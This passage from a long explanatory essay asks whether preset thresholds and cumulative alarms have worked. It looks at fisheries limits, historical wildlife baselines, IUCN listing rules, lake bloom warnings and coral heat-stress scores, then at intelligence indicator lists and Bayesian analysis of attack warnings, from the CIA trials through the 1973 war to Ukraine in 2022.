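Stohs gives another possible reason in *Sound the alarm*. The American hospitals already had an infection rate below 1 per cent, which left less room for improvement. The low rate also made an effect harder to detect, since the researchers had planned the trial around a rate of 1.33 per cent and a reduction of a quarter. But lack of data can't fully explain the result, because the confidence interval begins at 0.94, which makes a reduction as large as the 11 per cent in SHEWHART unlikely.

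The comparison groups also differed. The American hospitals without charts already had infection staff who reviewed their data and reported back, so the charts added less than they did in France.

Other trials also suggest that a better response isn't always what makes an alarm work. In the 2024 kidney trial, patients whose doctors received expert advice soon after the alert did no better than the others, while CONCERN appeared to reduce deaths without any new rules. A direct test would give every hospital the same charts and randomly choose which surgical teams had to meet and act on them.

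## Have archived records and fixed limits protected wildlife?

Fixed limits on fishing have probably helped fish stocks to recover, but countries adopted them alongside other measures, so it is uncertain how much the limits themselves contributed. Archived records often show a decline where there had appeared to be an increase, though there is little evidence that anyone acted differently as a result. In one small lake, a preset alarm fired early enough for researchers to reverse an algal bloom. A heat alarm for coral reefs predicts bleaching fairly well, but managers can do little when it fires.

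### What an older baseline changes

Direct counts of wild animals are scarce before about 1970. In *Choice of baseline affects historical population trends in hunted mammals*, Collins, Böhm and Collen (2020) estimated earlier populations of eight North American species from the fur records of the Hudson's Bay Company and the Canadian government. They used a model from fisheries research to calculate how large each population must have been to supply the known harvests. The median change was a 15 per cent decline from 1850 to 2009, but a 4 per cent increase from 1970 to 2009. Four species (the Arctic fox, bobcat, polar bear and beaver) had increased since 1970 but not since 1850.

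Fur harvests are an indirect measure because they also depend on prices and the number of trappers. Wildlife was not untouched in 1850 either, because the company had been buying furs since the seventeenth century. For an earlier period, *Quantifying the Extent of North American Mammal Extinction* uses fossils to estimate that 15 to 42 per cent of mammal species, depending on the region, disappeared as people first came to dominate the continent. No starting date is natural, so an assessor has to choose one and explain the choice.

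The length of the record matters just as much at sea. McClenachan, Ferretti and Baum (2012), in *From archives to conservation*, compared counts of nesting hawksbill turtles. Numbers had fallen by an average of 91 per cent on beaches with 52 to 107 years of records, but had risen by an average of 333 per cent on beaches with 8 to 31 years. The long and short records came from different beaches, so some of the gap may come from where people chose to start counting. But a short record that begins after a collapse can make a small recovery look like success.

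Old data are usually less precise. Catch rates since 1979 suggested that blue sharks in the Mediterranean had declined by about 39 per cent. A combination of sources going back to 1950 suggested a decline of 97 per cent, but with a confidence interval from 15 to 99 per cent. Older records can also make a decline look smaller. In the western North Atlantic, recent data suggested that blue sharks had declined by 60 per cent since the mid-1980s. Records from the 1950s onwards showed that their numbers had been stable or rising before then, so the overall loss may have been smaller.

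A baseline can sometimes be recovered even when nobody counted the animals. In *Diversity Under Pressure*, Collins, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied the DNA of 545 young Chinook salmon from California's Central Valley, caught between 1996 and 2018. They estimated the effective population size, which is roughly the number of fish that pass on their genes.

In a small population, chance makes some gene variants occur together more often than they otherwise would. Each generation reshuffles the chromosomes and breaks up these combinations, quickly for variants that are far apart and slowly for close neighbours. Distant variants therefore carry information about recent generations, and close ones about older generations.

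By this method, two of the three populations began to shrink around 1870, when mining was ruining many spawning streams. The decline steepened around the 1930s, when construction of large modern dams began. The dates assume a three-year generation. Some of the early estimates run into the millions, so Collins and colleagues treat the estimates as relative values, not counts of fish. An earlier study had sequenced the same salmon to tell the populations apart. Researchers could later ask a new question because the samples had been kept, and not only the measurements.

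### Did anyone decide differently?

None of these studies tested whether a revised assessment changed a decision. The genetic study came too late to affect the decision to protect the salmon, because the United States had listed the winter population as endangered in 1994. Collins and colleagues offer their results as a guide for future recovery goals.

McClenachan and colleagues give examples of historical evidence influencing conservation. They write that evidence of large historical declines helped build support for a ban on keeping oceanic whitetip sharks caught by accident in international waters of the Atlantic. That may be right, but recent data already showed declines of 50 to 70 per cent in the north-west Atlantic over 8 to 13 years, which might have been enough to build that support. In California, old photographs of anglers with their catches showed how much smaller the fish had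 become and drew the public into a debate about closing areas to fishing, though the areas might have been closed without the photographs.

The clearest case is the smalltooth sawfish, a ray that lives partly among mangroves. Under the US recovery plan, the species can't come off the endangered list unless at least 25 per cent of the mangrove habitat visible in aerial photographs from 1940 is available. The rule depends on the archived photographs, so officials can't simply treat today's coastline as normal.

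People may have access to old data and still not act on them. For western Atlantic bluefin tuna, the target stock size depends heavily on whether the calculation includes the 1970s, when more young fish were joining the population. The stock was at 15 per cent of its target if those years were included, but above the target if they were left out. McClenachan and colleagues argue that the longer record implied an almost complete halt to fishing, but the fishery stayed open. Scientists disagreed about which period to use, because if the ocean had become less productive since the 1970s, the old numbers might no longer have been attainable.

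### Ten years, three generations or 1750

The Red List of Threatened Species, run by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), uses preset thresholds to classify species. Under its main test of past decline, assessors compare a species' current population with its size ten years or three generations ago, whichever is longer. If the causes of the decline may still be at work, a loss of 30 per cent makes the species Vulnerable, 50 per cent makes it Endangered and 80 per cent makes it Critically Endangered.

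Counting in generations makes sense because ten years is a long time for a mouse and a short time for a turtle. It also requires archives that go back decades. Among marine species that McClenachan and colleagues found listed as Endangered or Critically Endangered under these rules, three generations averaged 45 years and exceeded 60 years for a quarter of the species.

Although the thresholds are fixed, the baseline moves forward with each assessment. Suppose a fish with a five-year generation fell from 100 to 10 between 1950 and 1980 and has stayed at 10 ever since. In 2025 the assessor compares it with 2010, three generations earlier, and finds no decline because the collapse happened before then. The species might still qualify under another test, such as one based on low numbers. In the salmon tests described earlier, rates of decline over three generations also predicted trouble less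 well than decline from a fixed baseline did.

IUCN's newer list for whole ecosystems deals with this problem directly. *Scientific Foundations for an IUCN Red List of Ecosystems* (Keith, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013) sets out its criteria. One test covers loss of area over 50 years, with the same thresholds of 30, 50 and 80 per cent. Another covers loss since about 1750, before industrial-scale exploitation, with thresholds of 50, 70 and 90 per cent.

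Suppose a forest covered 1,000 square kilometres in 1750 and 280 in 1975, and covers 260 now. Its loss of 7 per cent over the past 50 years would raise no concern, but its loss of 74 per cent since 1750 makes it Endangered. Few places have good maps from 1750, so assessors often estimate a forest's original area from where the soil and climate would suit it.

Keith and colleagues also ask assessors to describe each ecosystem's defining features and give a range for the point at which it would count as collapsed. That makes it harder to redefine collapse later, the way NASA redefined failure for its turbine blades. In trials on ecosystems from around the world, the results agreed with those of local experts. This suggests the method is consistent, but the trials didn't test whether the ecosystems rated most at risk are the ones that later collapse.

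Neither list has a response rule. A listing may persuade a government to act, but IUCN can't require it to.

### A limit and a rule for the catch

Fisheries managers agree in advance how to respond to changes in a fish stock. A limit reference point is a stock size below which they have agreed to stop fishing or cut it drastically. A harvest control rule is a formula for calculating the permitted catch from the latest estimate of the stock.

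Suppose scientists estimate that a stock would weigh 100,000 tonnes if nobody fished it. Managers set the limit at 20 per cent of that, or 20,000 tonnes. When the stock is above 40,000 tonnes, boats may take 20 per cent of it a year. Between 40,000 and 20,000, the permitted share falls in a straight line to zero:

permitted share = 20% × (stock − 20,000) / 20,000

| Estimated stock (tonnes) | Permitted share | Permitted catch (tonnes) |
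|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 |
| 40,000 | 20% | 8,000 |
| 30,000 | 10% | 3,000 |
| 24,000 | 4% | 960 |
| 20,000 or less | 0 | 0 |

The catch falls much faster than the stock. If the stock drops by a quarter, from 40,000 to 30,000 tonnes, the catch drops by more than 60 per cent. These cuts begin well before the stock reaches the limit, which should make a complete closure less likely.

The rule depends on a sound estimate of the unfished stock. If analysts dropped the earliest and richest years and estimated the unfished stock at 60,000 tonnes, the same percentages would set the limit at 12,000 tonnes, and cuts would start at 24,000. The rule would then allow a catch of 4,800 tonnes from a stock of 24,000 tonnes, instead of 960.

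Analysts often drop early years from stock assessments. McClenachan and colleagues cite a review by Prefontaine in which 32 per cent of North Atlantic assessments left out early data that previous assessments had used, discarding 24 years on average. For Icelandic cod, the discarded years were 1928 to 1954, when the average stock was six times as large as in recent years. There can be good technical reasons to drop early years, such as an uncalibrated change of ship or net, but dropping them turns a fixed reference point into a moving baseline. More data can also lead managers to lower a limit, as happened with Canada's northern cod in 2023.

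### Do managed stocks recover?

Ray Hilborn and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, gathered estimates for the stocks that scientists formally assess, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, their abundance was rising and had reached the proposed targets. In regions with less developed management, fishing pressure was about three times as high and stocks were about half as abundant.

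This is encouraging evidence for management as a whole, but we can learn little from it about limits in particular, because places that assess their fish stocks also tend to have catch quotas, inspectors, courts and enough money to pay boats to stop fishing. They may also import fish from places that don't assess their stocks.

*Identifying management actions that promote sustainable fisheries* (Melnychuk and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to separating the effects of each measure. It compiled management histories for 288 assessed fisheries and estimated how each stock's condition changed after managers introduced each measure. Rebuilding plans for depleted stocks had the largest effect and quickly reduced fishing pressure. Harvest control rules and the ratification of international fishing agreements also helped. The benefits accumulated as managers adopted more measures.

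The measures were not assigned at random, and several were often introduced within a few years of each other, so a statistical model can only partly separate their effects. Rebuilding plans also begin when a stock is doing badly, and some stocks would have improved anyway because a run of poor years for young fish had ended.

Rebuilding plans depend on preset thresholds, so they are not an alternative to them. In the United States, a stock that falls below a stated level legally counts as overfished. The regional fishery council then has two years to prepare a plan to reduce fishing, and the plan must normally aim for recovery within ten years. The evidence therefore supports a threshold with a compulsory response more strongly than a threshold alone.

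Even a strict response can fail, as the closure of the cod fishery in the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence did.

A more basic objection is that the recoveries may be partly an illusion. Fish stocks cannot be measured directly, so managers estimate their size with models that combine catches, surveys and assumptions about growth and death. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Graham Edgar and colleagues (2024) compared the estimates made in a given year for 230 fisheries with later estimates for the same year. The original estimates were generally too high for overfished stocks, low-value stocks and stocks in warming regions, and reported recoveries of overfished stocks were often wrong. After allowing for this bias, they calculated that the number of collapsed stocks (those below a tenth of their highest recorded level) was probably 85 per cent higher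 than current assessments indicate.

An overestimate does the most damage near the limit. In the example, if the real stock is 24,000 tonnes but the model estimates 30,000, the rule permits a catch of 3,000 tonnes instead of 960, more than three times as much. If the real stock is 18,000 tonnes but the model estimates 22,500, a fishery that should be closed stays open.

One reply is that the later estimates also come from models, so they aren't necessarily right where they differ from the earlier ones. However, they do use more data on the year in question, including how many fish of each age were found afterwards. Another reply is that the bias is too small to overturn the comparison between regions. If assessments overstated well-managed stocks by a quarter, a twofold advantage in abundance would still be 1.6-fold.

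That defence works less well for the 2021 analysis. Edgar and colleagues found the problem mainly in overfished stocks, the ones that get rebuilding plans, so some of the apparent benefit of those plans could come from optimistic models. The fall in fishing pressure is less likely to be a product of the models because catches are easier to measure than fish in the sea, although estimates of fishing pressure also depend partly on estimated stock size.

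A cautious manager can allow for the error by setting the limit higher or by using the lower end of the estimate. With either choice, the fleet gives up some catch in years when the model was right.

### An alarm on a small lake

Setting a fishery limit requires knowing roughly how far a fish stock can fall before it is in danger. In many ecosystems nobody knows where the danger point is, so researchers have looked for warning signs that can be used without knowing it.

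In theory, a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose that each day a lake keeps a fraction a of the previous day's departure from normal and receives a random shock with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the departures is then 1/√(1 − a²). If recovery slows so that a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the swings get larger, and their standard deviation rises from 1.15 to 2.29. Successive readings also become more alike, and the correlation between one day and the next (the autocorrelation) rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

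In *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017), Michael Pace of the University of Virginia and his colleagues tested whether such signs could prevent an algal bloom. They added nutrients to two lakes and left a third alone. They agreed to stop adding nutrients to the first lake when the statistical signs crossed preset boundaries, but added them to the second continuously.

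The experimental lake was Michigan's 2.7-hectare Peter Lake. According to *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019), the researchers began adding phosphorus and nitrogen on 1 June 2015 and stopped four weeks later, when the alarm went off. Algal pigments, oxygen and pH then fell rapidly to levels like those in the untouched lake. The continuously enriched lake developed a large bloom.

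The group used a method called quickest detection to decide when the signs had changed enough. Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) explain in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* that it compares an enriched lake with a reference lake. It adds up evidence over time, much as a CUSUM does. Both lakes have the same weather, so a heatwave is less likely to set off the alarm.

Few alarms have been tested so completely, from a preset boundary through an agreed response to a measured result. But the test covered one lake in one summer, and it is uncertain how bad the bloom would have become without the alarm. Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson (2019), in *Long-term studies and reproducibility*, report nine summers in which they added nutrients to Peter Lake. In two of them, far less algae grew than expected. One was 2014, when the lake received the same daily dose as in 2015 but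 for 87 days instead of 28. The water was unusually dark in both low-algae summers, which may have held the algae back.

But algae had clearly increased by the time the alarm fired in 2015. Chlorophyll, a measure of algae, averaged 15.6 milligrams per cubic metre during the enrichment, compared with 1.7 to 9.7 in most summers without added nutrients.

The response was also unusually easy because the researchers were adding the nutrients themselves and could stop in a day. A lake manager would have to deal with fertiliser already in the soil of many farms. Pace told the University of Virginia's news service that the system gave more than two weeks' warning, but that it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start (Samarrai 2017, *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*).

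The warning time is also unreliable. Wilkinson and colleagues found that warnings came between 1 and 61 days before a bloom across six experimental enrichments. One day gives a manager time only to put up a sign, though two months would be useful.

### Nine ordinary lakes

Most lakes have no matched lake for comparison and no instruments taking readings every few minutes. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the same family of signals on long-term plankton records from nine lakes around the world. They analysed the microscopic plants and animals in each lake separately, which gave 18 cases. Only four showed the kind of tipping point that the theory describes. Other lakes also changed abruptly, but in ways that may give no advance sign, for example because conditions around the lake had changed suddenly.

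O'Brien and colleagues tested the signals using whichever way of cleaning the data worked best for each method, but most methods still did no better than a coin toss. The best method, which combined several species, correctly classified 59 per cent of monthly records and 71 per cent of yearly ones, but both credible intervals included 50 per cent.

A high detection rate can be misleading if a model also raises many false alarms. One version of a machine-learning model recognised 92 per cent of the monthly records that led to a tipping point, but correctly classified only 20 per cent of the others. In a set like the study's, with 44 records that led to a tipping point and 242 that did not, more than four in five of this version's alarms would be false. Another version correctly classified 77 per cent of the records without a tipping point but caught only 12 per cent of those with one.

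These results don't contradict the experiment. The researchers pushed Peter Lake steadily in one direction, knew what they were pushing it towards and had a neighbouring lake for comparison. Instruments there took more than 30,000 readings, one every five minutes for 119 days, while the longest monthly record from the nine ordinary lakes had 342. However, Batt and colleagues found that one signal, autocorrelation, behaved similarly whether they analysed the Peter Lake data at short or long intervals, so taking readings more often may not be enough by itself.

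Simpler measures may serve managers better. Tassone, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms*, compared two kinds of alarm in eight US lakes. One fired when a statistical signal rose steadily, the other when the signal crossed a threshold. The threshold alarm caught more blooms, gave longer warning and raised fewer false alarms. The main early warnings came from water temperature and chlorophyll, which instruments measure directly, rather than from more elaborate estimates of how much oxygen the lakes' organisms produced and used.

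### Adding up heat on coral reefs

Corals bleach when heat makes them expel the algae that live in their tissue and supply most of their food. They can survive brief bleaching, but many die if it continues. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) uses satellites to track the danger, with a cumulative alarm called degree heating weeks.

The reference for each patch of sea is its normal temperature in the hottest month of the year. NOAA bases this on satellite records and adjusts it to represent the late 1980s and early 1990s. Each day it subtracts the reference from the current temperature. It then adds up the differences over the past 12 weeks, ignoring any below 1°C:

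degree heating weeks = (sum of daily differences of at least 1°C over the past 84 days) / 7

Four weeks at 1°C above the reference give a score of 4, as do two weeks at 2°C above it. NOAA expects significant coral bleaching at a score of 4, and severe bleaching with some deaths at 8.

The 1°C cut-off serves the same purpose as the slack in a CUSUM, but it is more abrupt because the score ignores a difference of 0.9°C and counts all of a 1.0°C difference. The score also includes only the last 12 weeks of heat, so one summer's stress doesn't carry over to the next.

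Like any cumulative alarm, this one needs a fixed reference. If the sea spends eight weeks at 1.5°C above the old normal, the score is 12, well into the range where corals die. If NOAA had raised the normal by 0.6°C to reflect a warming ocean, the difference would be 0.9°C and the score would be zero.

The score is a useful but imprecise predictor. In *Global warming transforms coral reef assemblages*, Terry Hughes and colleagues (2018) found that corals on the Great Barrier Reef started to die at scores of 3 to 4 in the 2016 heatwave, and that scores of 6 or more changed which species dominated the reef. NOAA's threshold of 8 was therefore too high to mark when corals there started to die.

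Liam Lachs and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-tuning heat stress algorithms to optimise global predictions of mass coral bleaching*, tested 234 versions of the score against 37,871 field observations. The best versions started counting heat at or below the normal maximum, without the extra degree, and added it up over 4 to 8 weeks instead of 12. They correctly predicted up to 310 more cases of bleaching than NOAA's version. This modest gain might shrink on new data because the researchers picked the best of so many versions.

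A fixed temperature also can't allow for changes in the corals. Sully and colleagues reported in 2019 that bleaching began at temperatures about half a degree higher in the most recent decade than in the one before. Some corals may have adapted, or the most sensitive ones may already have died. If they died, less bleaching doesn't mean the reef is safer, because it has already lost some of the corals the alarm was supposed to protect.

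The heat that began in 2023 went beyond NOAA's coral heat-stress scale, whose top alert started at a score of 8. NOAA added three higher levels, starting at 12, 16 and 20. At the highest, it expects more than 80 per cent of corals to die. It kept the same reference, so a score of 8 still means the same amount of heat. Between January 2023 and September 2025, about 84 per cent of the world's reef area experienced enough heat to cause bleaching.

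In Florida, the warning led restoration groups to move thousands of corals from underwater nurseries to tanks on land in the summer of 2023, and others to deeper, cooler water. This preserved some of the genetic variety that later breeding will need, but the groups could not move the reef itself. Derek Manzello and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 52,000 colonies of two important reef-building species after the heatwave. In the Florida Keys and the Dry Tortugas, at least 97.8 per cent had died.

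Managers elsewhere can limit diving and fishing, send survey teams or try shading small areas. Hughes and colleagues found in 2017 that good water quality and limits on fishing did little to protect the Great Barrier Reef from bleaching in extreme heat, though they may help a reef recover afterwards. Preventing the heat would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which reef managers do not control. Those cuts would also take far longer than the few weeks between a score of 4 and a score of 8.

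## Have indicator lists and counted-up evidence given warning of attack?

Sometimes they have, but nobody knows how reliably. Before several surprise attacks, analysts had enough evidence for a warning but explained it away piece by piece. Indicator lists and Bayes' theorem, a rule for combining evidence, are two ways of making analysts consider all the evidence together. The CIA tried the theorem on live problems between 1969 and 1976. None of the attacks the agency was watching for took place, so the trials did not test whether the method would warn of a real one.

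An attack is also harder to predict than coral bleaching, because an army can hide or disguise its preparations.

### Steps an attacker has to take

Around 1948, US intelligence agencies began to list the steps the Soviet Union would have to take, or would probably take, before starting a war. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning for the US government for about 30 years, explained the method in a manual that was secret when she wrote it in the early 1970s. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) calls each possible step an indicator. A report that the step is happening is an indication.

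Analysts write indicator lists in peacetime. They start with what every army must do, such as supplying its troops and moving them into position. They then add what they know of the adversary's doctrine and what it did in its last war or crisis. After the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, for example, analysts refined their lists to reflect how those armies had prepared.

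Each indicator also needs a normal level for comparison. Grabo judges how rare a step is by how often it has happened in peacetime, including in crises that ended without a war. Armies move troops for exercises every year, so a troop movement alone means little. Full national mobilisation almost never happens unless a country expects to fight. Sometimes the law sets the normal level. If it limits peacetime recalls of reservists to three months, a longer recall could mean that the government has passed secret wartime decrees.

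Such a list is a set of fixed reference points, but it has no rule for deciding how many indications are enough. Grabo expected little of it by itself, because even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and intelligence services will see only some of those. She thought ticking off items had never produced a warning and never would. The main benefit might be what analysts learned about the adversary while writing the list.

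Blanks on the list also need careful interpretation. An analyst who has good coverage of a railway and sees no troop trains might report "no evidence of troop movements", but so might an analyst who has no coverage and has therefore learned nothing.

### Why daily reports can mislead

Grabo wrote that "warning is cumulative, not merely current." She thought people paid too much attention to the latest news, which is often not the most informative.

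One reason is that preparations may be complete well before an attack. New indications can then stop appearing in the last ten days or two weeks, so a daily report has little new to describe and gives the impression that the danger has passed. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had moved to the border on 7–8 May and stayed ready for more than three months. On most days that summer, an analyst could have truthfully reported that those units had done nothing new.

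Evidence also arrives late and out of order. Grabo's remedy was to list every possible indication in a chronology by the date it happened, not the date it was reported. This may show that events that seemed unrelated began in the same week.

Strict standards of proof for each item can also hide a build-up. Analysts who kept the official count of enemy units usually added a unit only after identifying and locating it. Two North Vietnamese regiments reached South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65, but these analysts took ten months to accept that the regiments were there. Grabo preferred to reason from a sample. If some units are known to be mobilising, unseen units probably are too.

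She wrote, however, that leisurely preparations with no apparent deadline usually mean a long-term growth in strength rather than an approaching war. The Soviet Union added forces along the Chinese border for years without invading, but it rushed troops towards Czechoslovakia before invading. A cumulative alarm based on troop numbers alone could have gone off over the Chinese border build-up and stayed on for years. The rule about urgency has exceptions, such as North Korea, which prepared its attack of June 1950 without any visible hurry.

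Grabo therefore weighed the military evidence together with five questions about the adversary's leaders. Are they committed to the goal? Could force achieve it, at least in part? Do they have enough forces? Have they run out of political options? Is the risk tolerable? If every answer was yes, she considered an attack probable.

### Five weak reports

Bayes' theorem gives a way to add up the evidence. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes the version that CIA analysts tested:

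new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if an attack is coming, divided by its probability if no attack is coming. If troops are twice as likely to move to the border before an attack as at other times, the ratio is 2.

Suppose the odds of an attack start at 1 to 20, a probability of about 5 per cent. Five independent reports then arrive, each twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not. Each report doubles the odds, so the five together raise them to 32 to 20, a probability of about 62 per cent.

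An analyst who weighs each report alone, going back to 1 to 20 every time, gets odds of 2 to 20. That is a 9 per cent chance, which seems too low to justify a warning, so the analyst dismisses all five. (The logarithms of the ratios add up, much as evidence does in a CUSUM.)

The result depends heavily on whether the reports are independent. If all five come from the same overheard telephone call, they count as one report, and the right answer is 9 per cent.

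| Independent reports among the five | Odds of attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 20 | 9% |
| 2 | 4 to 20 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 to 20 | 29% |
| 4 | 16 to 20 | 44% |
| 5 | 32 to 20 | 62% |

Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, calls this false confirmation and describes it as a constant hazard in a crisis.

Reports from five different places can also be dependent if they have a common cause. Suppose each of five signs always appears before an attack and half the time in peace, so seeing one doubles the odds of an attack. If the signs are independent, all five appear together in peace only 1 time in 32. But if one military exercise produces all of them, they appear together in peace half the time, and seeing all five is no more informative than seeing one.

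A related problem is that "no attack" covers several possibilities. Zlotnick considers a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. The move would be surprising if the large country intended to leave its neighbour alone, but not if it intended to frighten the neighbour into giving way. An analyst who already suspects a bluff will therefore give the troop movement a ratio close to 1, and the odds of attack will hardly change.

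Analysts must also count the evidence against an attack. If the army has not called up its reserves, and that is half as likely when an attack is coming as when one is not, the ratio is one half. In the example, this would cancel one of the five reports and lower the probability from 62 to 44 per cent.

### Six analysts and a war that did not happen

The CIA first tried Bayes' theorem on old crises. For China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, a replay of the evidence gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a major intervention by mid-November, about ten days before the main Chinese offensive. For the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the odds were more than 3 to 1 against in mid-September. They had risen to 1 to 1 by the end of the first week of October, a week before the US discovered the missiles.

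Grabo warned that such replays make the method look better than it is, because nobody can recreate the confusion and pressure of the time. She also thought that the analysts who had studied the Korean evidence most closely would have given odds as high as 5 to 1 without using the theorem.

A live test came in 1969, after fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border. In August, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes how six senior analysts, each from a different CIA office, judged whether the Soviet Union would attack China during September.

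On 30 August the analysts put the probability of an attack at 20, 20, 25, 35, 40 and 85 per cent. Each week in September they gave a new estimate based on their own judgement and listed the events of the past week that had influenced them, such as the lack of any call-up of Soviet reservists. The organisers merged the lists and removed duplicates so that the events were roughly independent. Each analyst then estimated how likely it was that each event had really happened, and how likely the event would be if an attack was coming and if one was not. A version of Bayes' theorem turned these answers into a second probability for each analyst, which became the starting point for the next week.

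The calculated probability was always below the intuitive one for five of the six analysts, and always above it for the sixth, who had started at 85 per cent. September passed without an attack, so the calculation was more accurate than intuition for the five and less accurate for the sixth.

This five-to-one result is weaker evidence than it appears, because all six analysts were judging the same event. Any method that tended to produce low probabilities of attack would have looked good. The five analysts who did better with the theorem had all started below 50 per cent, and the one who did worse had started above it. The calculation may therefore have made the analysts' opinions more extreme without making them more accurate. If the Soviet Union had attacked after the same events, the theorem would have made five analysts less accurate and one more accurate.

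The question was also unclear. Fisk describes the first hypothesis in different places as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities, as a nuclear attack and as the outbreak of war. Analysts who understood it differently could have given different numbers even if they agreed about the evidence.

Fisk valued the method as a system of accounting, and did not claim that it was better at forecasting. It recorded why people disagreed. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Peking in September, one analyst saw the visit as a strong sign that there would be no war, while the analyst who had started at 85 per cent considered it irrelevant. Without the exercise, their colleagues might have known only that the two disagreed overall.

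### The CIA's later programme

From 1974 to 1976, the CIA's Office of Political Research used Bayes' theorem in regular reports on the risk of a major North Vietnamese offensive, a war between the Soviet Union and China, and a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. According to Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, analysts sent in any evidence they thought relevant, and a coordinator returned the combined list to all of them. Working alone, each analyst then rated every item, so that senior or forceful colleagues would not dominate.

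Most items of evidence were weak. In one simplified example, an analyst starts with a 10 per cent chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria. Israel's finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks this remark is 99 per cent likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80 per cent likely if it is not. The remark therefore raises the probability of a planned attack from 10 to 12 per cent. The analyst would need eleven independent items of this strength to raise it above 50 per cent.

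The office had to decide how long evidence should count. Evidence loses value with age, since a promise a government makes in January is a weaker guide to its plans in June. But if analysts discard evidence too soon, they lose the benefit of adding it up. The office kept only the evidence from a fixed period and combined it with starting probabilities that the analysts updated from time to time. This method is partly a moving baseline. If a build-up lasted longer than the period, its early signs would drop out of the calculation and count only if the analysts had allowed for them in their new starting probabilities, which they set by intuition.

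Some analysts also chose their ratings to get the result they wanted. This was rare, and it nearly ended when the office stopped putting names on the calculated lines and gave analysts a separate chart for their personal opinions.

Schweitzer concluded that the studies had "successfully predicted non-events". The calculated probabilities moved towards "no war" earlier than the analysts' intuition did. But no predicted attack occurred, and he acknowledged that the method's value as a predictor would be hard to know until one did. He considered it a useful addition to ordinary analysis, though too cumbersome for a crisis. The reports were at least three days old when they reached readers.

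### October 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and achieved almost complete surprise, despite warning signs that are standard items on indicator lists. Egypt had called up reservists and brought guns and bridging equipment to the Suez Canal. Syria had moved artillery and air defences forward. In the last two days before the attack, the Soviet Union had flown its advisers' families out of both countries.

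Israeli military intelligence explained the Egyptian activity as Egypt's autumn exercise. Egypt had held many exercises before, and Saad el-Shazly, its chief of staff, later wrote that his army had called up and released reservists more than 20 times before the war. Israel had also raised its own alert in the spring of 1973, at considerable cost, and no attack had followed.

In Bayesian terms, the exercises had reduced the likelihood ratio of a call-up. Call-ups had once been rare but were now common in peacetime, so another one was only weak evidence that an attack was coming. The analysts were right to give it less weight, which is why the deception was so effective. If they had kept their old idea of normal, every exercise would have set off an alarm.

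A better defence would have been to look for things an exercise didn't explain, such as the departure of the Soviet families. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's southern command, argued in two papers in the first days of October that the exercise might be a cover for war, but his superior did not pass them on.

Israeli intelligence also relied on a preset condition, which became known as "the Concept". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This had been a reasonable reading of Egyptian thinking, but Israeli intelligence did not revise it after President Anwar Sadat decided in late 1972 to fight without the aircraft.

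The Agranat Commission, which investigated for the Israeli government, found in 1974 that military intelligence had received plenty of warning signs. It blamed the agency's persistent belief in the Concept and its readiness to explain the signs as a military exercise. An American post-mortem in December 1973 similarly found that US agencies had plentiful and ominous, though not conclusive, evidence.

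The historian Uri Bar-Joseph adds that Israel had secret listening devices in Egypt that could have given clearer evidence. By his account, the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, delayed switching them on, while other leaders believed they were working and took the lack of warning from them as evidence that nothing was happening.

A highly placed Egyptian source finally gave a clear warning about ten hours before the attack, too late for Israel to mobilise most of its reserves.

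### Ukraine, 2021–22

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 seems to be the opposite case. The US government warned its allies in the autumn of 2021 and the public by early December, when officials described a Russian plan to use up to 175,000 troops.

Russia's actions and statements could also have made its build-up near Ukraine seem normal. It had massed troops there in the spring of 2021 and then announced a withdrawal. In February 2022 it described its deployment in Belarus as an exercise, and on 15 February it said some units were going home. US officials replied that the force was still growing.

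Indicator lists are good for catching some of the evidence that Russia was preparing to attack Ukraine. In late January 2022, Reuters reported that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border. Blood doesn't keep for long, and an army has little use for large stocks of it in an ordinary exercise. The number of troops and the distance many of them had travelled were also unusual.

But the US had more than these visible signs. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that the early warning to President Biden drew on intercepted communications and human sources as well as satellite images, and described Russia's war plans in some detail. This makes it hard to judge how much the indicators contributed to the warning.

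France could see the troops too, but its intelligence services doubted that Russia would attack. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that the services had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. German and Ukrainian leaders also had doubts. So the visible build-up showed that Russia could attack, but not that it would. The US was probably more confident largely because it had information about Russia's plans, though some allies remained unconvinced even after the US shared some of that information with them.

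Several independent analysts, including Michael Kofman and Rob Lee, concluded by January that a large attack was likely. They worked mainly from public evidence such as satellite photographs and videos of military trains. This suggests that a careful observer could have anticipated the attack from visible indicators. But the US government had already published its own warning, so these forecasts don't clearly show that the indicators alone were enough.

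The warning did not prevent the invasion, but it gave the US and Britain time to send more weapons. Ukraine also moved some of its aircraft and air defences shortly before the first strikes.

### The missing comparison

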